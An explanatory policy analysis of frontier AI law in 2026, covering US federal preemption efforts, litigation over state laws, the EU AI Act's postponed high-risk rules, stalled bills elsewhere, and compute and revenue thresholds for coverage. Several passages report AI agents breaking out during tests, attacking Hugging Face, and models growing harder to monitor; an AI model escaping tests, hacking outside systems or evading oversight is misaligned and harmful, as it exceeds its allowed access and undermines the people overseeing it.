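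Two parts of the order could matter for frontier laws such as California's SB 53, which works mainly by making developers publish and report information. One told Commerce to list laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The other concerns an FCC disclosure standard, which would largely overlap with SB 53. However, Congress has never clearly given the FCC power over AI models, so a court might well reject such a standard. The FCC's deadline ran from the publication of Commerce's list, which was due by 11 March. Commerce had still not published it in May 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

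The order did little to discourage the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, quoted a policy analyst who said legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying the state was "pretty independent".

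### The litigation task force and the courts

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), repeated the order's legal grounds: that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. In November the department created a separate task force with a different job, coordinating its enforcement work on AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

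Neither of the two specific grounds looks strong against a frontier safety law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. That makes it hard to argue that a state law is invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change how they work. The second ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and there are no binding federal safety rules for frontier models. A claim that SB 53 forces companies to speak might do better because courts limit compelled disclosure, though they also accept many requirements to disclose facts about safety.

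The first state AI law that the administration is known to have attacked was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only one that Trump's order had singled out. The law would make companies guard against bias in AI systems used for decisions such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate bias.

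Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, Jenner & Block reported. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a state bill would remove the law's bias audits and delay its start to January 2027. The federal intervention may have encouraged the bill, but Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law in 2025, before the task force existed.

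xAI has had less success elsewhere. It sued Minnesota in July over a ban on technology that creates fake nude images of people. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

By early December there were no public reports of the government or a company suing over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act. Developers may think the duties are too light to be worth a public fight. That could change if states adopt stronger rules, such as the shutdown powers Newsom proposed in November.

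### The federal proposals of 2026

In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws that did not fit the administration's approach and to pass laws on children, intellectual property and free speech. The Associated Press's summary did not mention catastrophic risk. A week later, six Democratic senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to cancel Trump's December order. Senator Brian Schatz argued that states should not lose money for acting while Congress worked out its own rules (Schatz's office, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). The bill had little chance of becoming law because Trump could veto it.

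The June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered a more serious trade. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would have displaced part of California's watermark law and all of its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would have "federalized" the three states' frontier laws.

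Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between "federalized" and preempted. In practice, developers would have had similar duties under federal law, and state attorneys general could have enforced them. In some respects the federal rules were tougher. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft required audits twice a year and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, while SB 53 requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

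Under the draft, states could not have added to the federal rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". If Congress had passed the draft in June, California could not have adopted most of Newsom's November proposals until 2029, because rules on testing and shutdown apply to how companies develop models. The hacking incidents that prompted those proposals happened only weeks after the draft came out, which shows how quickly federal rules can become outdated.

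A federal ceiling on state rules is less risky if it expires after three years. State laws would then come back into force unless Congress voted to extend the ceiling, and opponents of an extension could block it at any of the points where a bill can stall. If the ceiling were permanent, raising it would take a new federal bill, which its opponents could block at any of the same points.

House Democratic leaders, unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the preemption. In September, Senate negotiators also sought to limit preemption to some catastrophic risks. Warner's bill left the question for later.

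House plans from November 2026, after the midterms, would set federal floors, leaving stronger state rules in place. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stronger than a 15-day one, but other comparisons are harder. If a state required a yearly audit by any qualified firm and federal law required one every two years by a licensed firm, neither rule would be clearly stronger. A cautious developer would have to satisfy both unless a court or agency settled the matter. A floor with many such overlaps would give developers little of the uniformity they want. It would also be hard to win Trump's approval for a floor, because his December order called for a framework that forbids conflicting state laws.

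### The case for one national rule

Trump argued in his order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals. But very few of these concern frontier safety, and the three frontier laws that exist closely resemble each other and put their main duties on large companies. A developer that met the toughest version of each duty, by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor every year, would satisfy most of what the other laws require.

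The patchwork argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Fifty legislatures could define an incident differently or require different tests of the same model. One state could demand that a developer publish details another state wanted kept secret. No single policy would then satisfy both states, and the extra work would fall on safety teams as well as lawyers. But a broad override now would remove the three similar laws to prevent conflicts that have not yet appeared.

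Cruz and Trump stress competition with China more than any other argument. After the moratorium failed, Cruz said China would be pleased, according to MarketBeat. The concern is reasonable if rules delay American models by months, since a lead in AI may matter for national security. But the argument needs an estimate of that delay, and publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents probably take little time compared with training and testing a model. A state power to stop a release could cause a longer delay, which is a reason to look closely at strong state rules, and equally at strong federal ones.

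The best argument for a national rule is that frontier developers sell the same model across the country, so a California rule affects Texans, who cannot vote in California. The federal government also has classified intelligence and nuclear weapons laboratories, which state offices lack, and some of the most important tests concern nuclear weapons. Trahan's office made a version of this argument when it said that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong" at the federal level.

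Defenders of state laws can accept nearly all of this. An attack with a biological weapon would also cross state borders, so the same reasoning supports a strong federal standard. But it does not follow that Congress should remove state rules when it has nothing to replace them with.

### The case for waiting until a federal standard exists

The dispute over preemption follows party lines less closely than most in Washington. Blackburn, a conservative Republican who normally supports Trump, said on the Senate floor in July 2025 that Congress had not passed laws on children's safety or copyright and AI. "But you know who has passed it?" she said. "The states." Texas, Cruz's own state, enacted an AI law less than three weeks after he proposed cutting off funds to states that regulated AI.

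Her argument is stronger now, because Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law. If the House version of the ten-year moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI would have been bound only by voluntary commitments, with no American statute requiring it to publish a safety framework or report a critical incident.

Supporters of preemption reply that state laws are what make a federal law possible. Companies that would otherwise oppose federal rules may accept them in exchange for relief from state ones. A federal floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, leaves out the main thing that industry and Republican senators want, so the bill may not get 60 votes. On this view, it makes sense for Cruz to insist on dealing with federal rules and preemption together.

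But the same reasoning is also a reason to oppose a moratorium. A company already freed from state rules has little reason to accept federal ones, so if Congress overrode state laws without setting a federal standard, it would give up the concession and get no safety duties in return. Cantwell and Schatz can hold out for a strong standard because the state laws remain in force while they wait.

Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, criticised the June draft and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That test should also cover timing. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official 180 days to write the main rules, and agencies often miss deadlines, as Commerce did with its list of state laws. If an override took effect on the day the president signed a bill, developers could spend six months or more under neither state nor federal duties. Congress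 could avoid this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when the federal rule that replaces it takes effect, though companies would wait a little longer for uniformity.

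## Postponement: rules enacted or promised but put off

A safety law can pass every vote, escape a veto and survive preemption, yet still bind nobody because legislators postpone its start date. They can also keep the date but give existing products a grace period, or delay the duties until someone else writes the technical standards. More simply, a government can announce a bill and never introduce it.

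The largest example is the European Union's AI Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses by a year or more, but it did not postpone the duties on frontier developers.

### The old dates and the new ones

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or serving as a safety component in a medical device. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its use. The strictest of these are the EU's frontier rules, which cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations.

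| Duty or power | Original start | Start now | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
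| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 4 months for those systems |

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the omnibus did not suspend or defer duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models.

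The EU AI Act included a grace period for frontier developers from the start. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under that version, the high-risk rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission decided that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

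Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, companies could not have known when their duties would begin, and anyone who delayed the standards would also have delayed the law. But Parliament and the Council chose the latest dates the Commission's version allowed, which ruled out an earlier start.

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Votes against barely rose between March and June, but abstentions increased more than sevenfold. Many members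 were therefore unhappy with the final deal but unwilling to vote against it.

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The official text appeared on 24 July, "at the very last minute", according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started.

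### The case for the delay

The omnibus postpones the dates on the grounds that the standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. If no standard exists yet, the company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and it may have to redo the work when the standard comes out. Some products also need approval from an outside assessment body, and if too few of these exist, a company may be unable to sell a safe product legally.

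Supporters of the delay gave different reasons for it. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who helped steer the bill through Parliament, said it was about legal certainty and preserved the Act's architecture. His conservative counterpart, Arba Kokalari of Sweden, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The arrival of the missing standards would remove one reason for delay, but the argument about red tape could still be made in December 2027.

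### The case against it

The strongest objection to postponing companies' duties is that it rewards the Commission and the governments for being late. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervision. The Commission and the governments then cited the missing guidance and authorities as grounds for the postponement. None of this proves that anyone was late on purpose, but the people the rules would protect, such as job applicants whom a biased system rejects, did not cause the delay.

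A shorter delay might also have been enough. For general-purpose models, the Act's duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, so companies had to prepare but did not yet risk a fine. The EU could have done something similar for high-risk systems. That would have worked better for stand-alone systems, most of which providers can assess themselves, than for products that need outside approval before sale.

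The 16-month delay also allows more high-risk systems to avoid the rules, because the Act exempts those on the market before the rules begin until their design changes significantly. The omnibus confirms that one unit is enough, so a company that sells a single copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can go on selling the same system for years without meeting the new requirements. Companies update most software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but a company that wants to keep one has a reason not to improve its product. The original Act set a final deadline only for systems meant for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changed.

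### Why nobody could veto the delay

No single member of the European Parliament or national government could have stopped the omnibus. Parliament decides at this stage by a majority of votes cast, and abstentions don't count. If all 174 members who abstained in June had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 423 to 231. To defeat it, opponents would also have had to persuade nearly 100 of its supporters to switch sides.

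Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, but they could not block a law in the Council on their own, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. A single state can, however, block a change to a proposal if the Commission opposes the change, because the Council then needs unanimity. The Commission usually accepts the negotiated compromise, which avoids the need for a unanimous vote.

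These rules protect a law from a lone opponent, but not from a delay that most governments and most members want. Three features of the process helped this delay pass.

The Commission proposes EU laws, so it could choose when to ask for a delay. It waited until less than nine months before the deadline, when the standards were clearly not going to be ready. If the EU had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 without the standards. This gave opponents of the delay the procedural advantage, but they had to defend an outcome that few companies or governments were ready for.

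No one voted on the delay. A standards committee can hold back a law by missing its target, and a government can do so by not setting up an authority. Neither needs the majorities required to amend the law, and no one can veto either kind of delay.

Finally, negotiators put a popular measure in the same bill. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe linked the ban to a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. In June, members who opposed the delay but wanted the ban had to vote for both or neither, which may explain some of the abstentions.

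### Has the Commission used its powers over frontier models?

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. It could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission had few staff for this work. Days before the start, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

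The Commission has used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

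In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as the German news agency dpa-AFX reported on the 9th in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It later asked both companies for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

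By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, imposed a fine or restricted a model under these powers. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

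Four months is not long for a regulator to prepare its first case, and this one is legally awkward because the Act exempts research and the models broke out during tests. Stanciuc reported that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts doubted that the Act reached so far. The timing also complicates the case, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the enforcement powers began. OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The one-year grace period had looked like a technical detail in 2024, but the first serious incident happened before it ended.

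### Colorado: a delay in place of an agreement

Colorado's AI Act, which xAI challenged in court, is an anti-discrimination law, not a frontier law. It resembles the EU's high-risk rules but was postponed for a different reason.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They tried to rewrite it at a special session in August 2025, but talks between the sponsors, technology companies and consumer groups broke down. Legislators instead passed a bill that only moved the effective date to 30 June 2026.

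The two sides could agree only on a new date, because each could hope to do better later. This first delay changed none of the act's duties, but it gave opponents more time to change them. Because of it, the law was still not in force in the spring of 2026, when xAI sued and legislators took up the bill to weaken and further delay it.

### Canada: a bill that died with the session

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, and the government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. Critics complained that the act left too much for ministers to settle by regulation. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee two and a half years after its introduction.

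On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the governor general had agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ends the session, and unfinished government bills die with it. The House can vote to revive them in the next session, but an election followed in April. The new government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would not simply bring the old bill back.

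Trudeau's decision to prorogue Parliament ended this bill more completely than Cruz's objection ended Warner's, but he made it because his party was in a leadership crisis, not because of AI. The slow committee work mattered at least as much, since prorogation would not have stopped the bill if it had passed by the end of 2024.

### Britain: a bill that nobody has introduced

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Ministers then put off the bill several times. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated in late 2026 that international principles should come before a domestic bill,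 although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

One can reasonably argue for seeking international agreement before passing a British law. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British law different from other countries' might lead them to delay releases in Britain without making the models safer. Agreed principles could also make a later bill easier to write. But an agreement depends on other governments, including the Trump administration. Britain could pass a modest law on safety frameworks and incident reports in the meantime, as California did without waiting for Congress.

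This kind of delay is the hardest to oppose. Members of Parliament cannot amend or vote down a bill the government has not introduced. They can introduce their own, but the government controls most of the time for debate, and such bills rarely become law without its help. The EU had to pass a statute to break its promise about August 2026, whereas a British government can keep postponing a bill without a vote.

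### How far postponement differs from repeal

A postponed duty takes effect on its new date unless the law changes again, while a repealed duty returns only if legislators pass it again. The difference matters in the EU, where another delay would need the Commission, Parliament and the Council to agree. It matters much less in Britain, where there is no date, and doesn't apply in Canada, where there is no longer a bill.

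The duties can change during the wait, however, and the omnibus changed several of them in the same law that moved the dates:

- Machinery left the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028.
- The definition of a "safety component" became narrower, so fewer products with AI features will count as high-risk.
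- The Commission can switch off particular requirements for products where other EU laws already give at least as much protection.
- The duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025, became a duty to take measures that support their understanding.

The core requirements for stand-alone systems, such as risk management and human oversight, remained, so for those systems the change was mostly a postponement. For machinery it was closer to a transfer, and whether the protection stays the same depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

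How companies used the extra time is harder to establish. Steptoe advised its clients not to slow down. Garrigues told companies to reassess projects already under way, so some that prepared early for August 2026 have had to revise their plans. The Commission is still preparing too. In November it published a draft form for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and Uuk reported that the Commission would take comments until 15 January 2027.

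Companies whose duties were not postponed had a fixed date and a regulator who would soon ask questions, both good reasons to start work. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, which became a duty in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that the AI Office, in its August requests, assumed providers had used their grace year to draft documents and check whether their models posed systemic risk. However, signing a code takes little effort, and the AI Office's assumption does not prove that providers complied.

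The omnibus says that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". The last postponement took just over eight months from proposal to law. At that pace, if the standards and guidance are late again, the Commission would need to propose another postponement by late March 2027 to move the December date.

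## Scope: which developers and models are covered

Even after it takes effect, a frontier AI law binds only the developers and models that fit its definitions. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. Most of that year's models from a leading developer were therefore not "frontier models" under any of the three state laws.

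### The definitions side by side

The California entry below comes from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entry comes from the bill amending the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois entry relies on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The entry for the main House bill relies on Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

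| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Revenue or cost test | Harm in view | What triggers duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year in revenue for the main duties | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Training, internal use and release |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
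| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Virtually the same as California | Release of a new or substantially modified model; yearly audits |
| EU, AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption | None | No figures; serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale | Reaching the threshold; placing the model on the EU market |
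| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Over 10^26, adjustable by rule | Duties rise with the developer's size | Catastrophic risk, with thresholds in each developer's framework | Development and release |

The state laws use compute, not the definition of catastrophic risk, to determine who is covered. The definition determines which dangers a safety framework must address and, in part, which incidents a developer must report.

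These thresholds are hard to apply precisely. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so a model that stole $20 million from each of 100 companies would meet the billion-dollar test only if a court treated the thefts as one event. No one can predict whether an unprecedented attack would kill 40 people or 60. New York's original bill set the figure at 100 people, so the amendments slightly widened the act's scope here, although they weakened the act elsewhere.

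The EU's definition has no figures and covers more kinds of harm. For example, large-scale discrimination could count in Europe but not in California. This gives the Commission more room to act but leaves developers less certain about what they have to prevent.

A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October uses the American figures differently, to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This test is much harder to meet than SB 53's "foreseeable and material" standard because the risk must be imminent.

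### What a training operation is

A training operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, done while training a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data). For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

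Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that speed, 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach 10^26 operations.

The California and New York texts count "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision. Chips perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of months and only one of them exceed the compute threshold.

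### Why legislators chose compute

The case for setting scope by training compute is that, for years, developers got more capable models mainly from larger training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that more capable models can also do more harm, because many of their abilities, such as automated hacking, have both good and bad uses. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

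SB 53 lists what California should look for in any future definition. A developer should be able to tell early whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, because leading laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone relying on those estimates would have thought SB 53 covered more of Anthropic's models than it did.

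The link between compute and capability has also weakened. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, or about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The estimate is rough, but even at a much slower rate, models with dangerous abilities would soon fall below a fixed compute threshold.

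### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each frontier model it releases. Only a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write a safety framework and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state.

Legislators added a revenue test while the bill was in the California Assembly. A committee first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an Assembly analysis. Legislators later raised it, and a later analysis lists the increase among the changes they made to address opposition. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

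But revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the main duties. New York's original test, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, was based on training costs and would have covered this start-up.

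A cost threshold could miss some dangerous models because, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047, a cheaper model may be just as dangerous as an expensive one. A test that a developer could meet through either revenue or spending would cover rich start-ups with little revenue without adding many small firms.

### A leading model at 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains the 500-billion-parameter model described above and releases it in early 2027, when all three state laws are in force. The model is among the best in the world, and the company has never trained a larger one.

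- California, New York and Illinois: not covered. The model is 40% below the line. The company is not a frontier developer, and its revenue makes no difference.
- European Union: covered if the company offers the model there. Its compute is six times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk, and the company has to notify the Commission.
- FRONTIER Act: not covered under the threshold in the bill, although the new under secretary could later change it.
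- Anthropic's draft bill: covered, because it sets the line at 10^25.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computing operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) toward a model's training total. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. This stops developers from avoiding coverage by splitting one large training run into stages.

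However, it does not bring the smaller Claude models under the law. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that Anthropic had clarified that its figures include training after the first stage, and quotes Kaplan as writing that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26.

### A developer with one model above the line

Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting it. That is an outsider's inference, but a single model above that threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. SB 53 applies the term to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the definition includes no way to lose that status.

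The status does not bring the company's other models under the law. SB 53 attaches almost every safety duty to frontier models:

- The safety framework applies to the developer's "frontier models".
- The developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models. For other general-purpose models, the act encourages reports but does not require them.
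- The summaries it sends the state about internal use cover only its frontier models.

A company that trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 6 × 10^25 must meet all these requirements for the first and none for the second, even if better algorithms have made the second more dangerous. The amended RAISE Act uses the same wording for its framework, transparency report and incident requirements. The Illinois act shares California's definition of a frontier model and requires documents when a developer releases one, so the smaller model would probably be exempt there too.

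The AI Act also applies model by model, but its threshold for systemic-risk duties is lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A European developer with one model above that threshold and another below it would have those duties only for the first. For the second, it would still have the basic documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

Anthropic has argued that the American compute threshold is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed it trained models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to affect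 it more than most, although a leading laboratory can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than its smaller competitors.

McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the law. This is less certain, since McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had found the attack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to compute or to the definition of a critical safety incident. A lower compute threshold would bring a similar attack into the law only if compute was the reason. Because the narrow incident definition may have been the reason instead, California would need to change both to be sure of getting a report next time.

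### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Suppose a 20-person firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to adapt it for legal work. SB 53 counts the original training towards the adapted model's total, so it is probably still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold for a frontier model. The firm used only 1/20,000 as much as the original training, so on the most natural reading it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

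That is sensible for legal software. It is worse if the firm removes the safeguards from the frontier model and publishes it, because the firm would have no obligations to the state. The original developer would still have duties, but the statute does not require it to track what others do with copies.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a proportion instead. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in this example, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, thousands of times more than the firm used. Like California, the EU would exempt the small firm whether it added legal vocabulary or removed the safeguards, because both tests depend only on how much work someone did on a model.

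Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it produce answers, and trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. The student can inherit much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts compute used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch is a separate model, and the statute does not mention the teacher's contribution. If the teacher took 5 × 10^26 operations and the student 3 × 10^25, the student therefore falls below the compute threshold. If the developer then keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student, California gets information about the teacher's internal use but no transparency report on the model being sold.

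New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. Small models can now do what large ones recently could, so dropping the clause may matter as much as the fines and the ban on dangerous releases, which attracted more attention in the negotiations.

The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's training total. If a student model used 8 × 10^24 operations in training and a teacher model used another 3 × 10^24 to generate its training data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the European threshold of 10^25. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher would still not count.

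### A model used only inside the company

SB 53 takes into account that a developer can benefit from a model, and lose control of it, without selling it. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The transparency report, however, is due only when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count as deployment.

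New York has the same rules, except that its new state office has to agree to the timetable if a large developer does not want to report on internal use every three months. In California, the developer can choose its own reasonable timetable.

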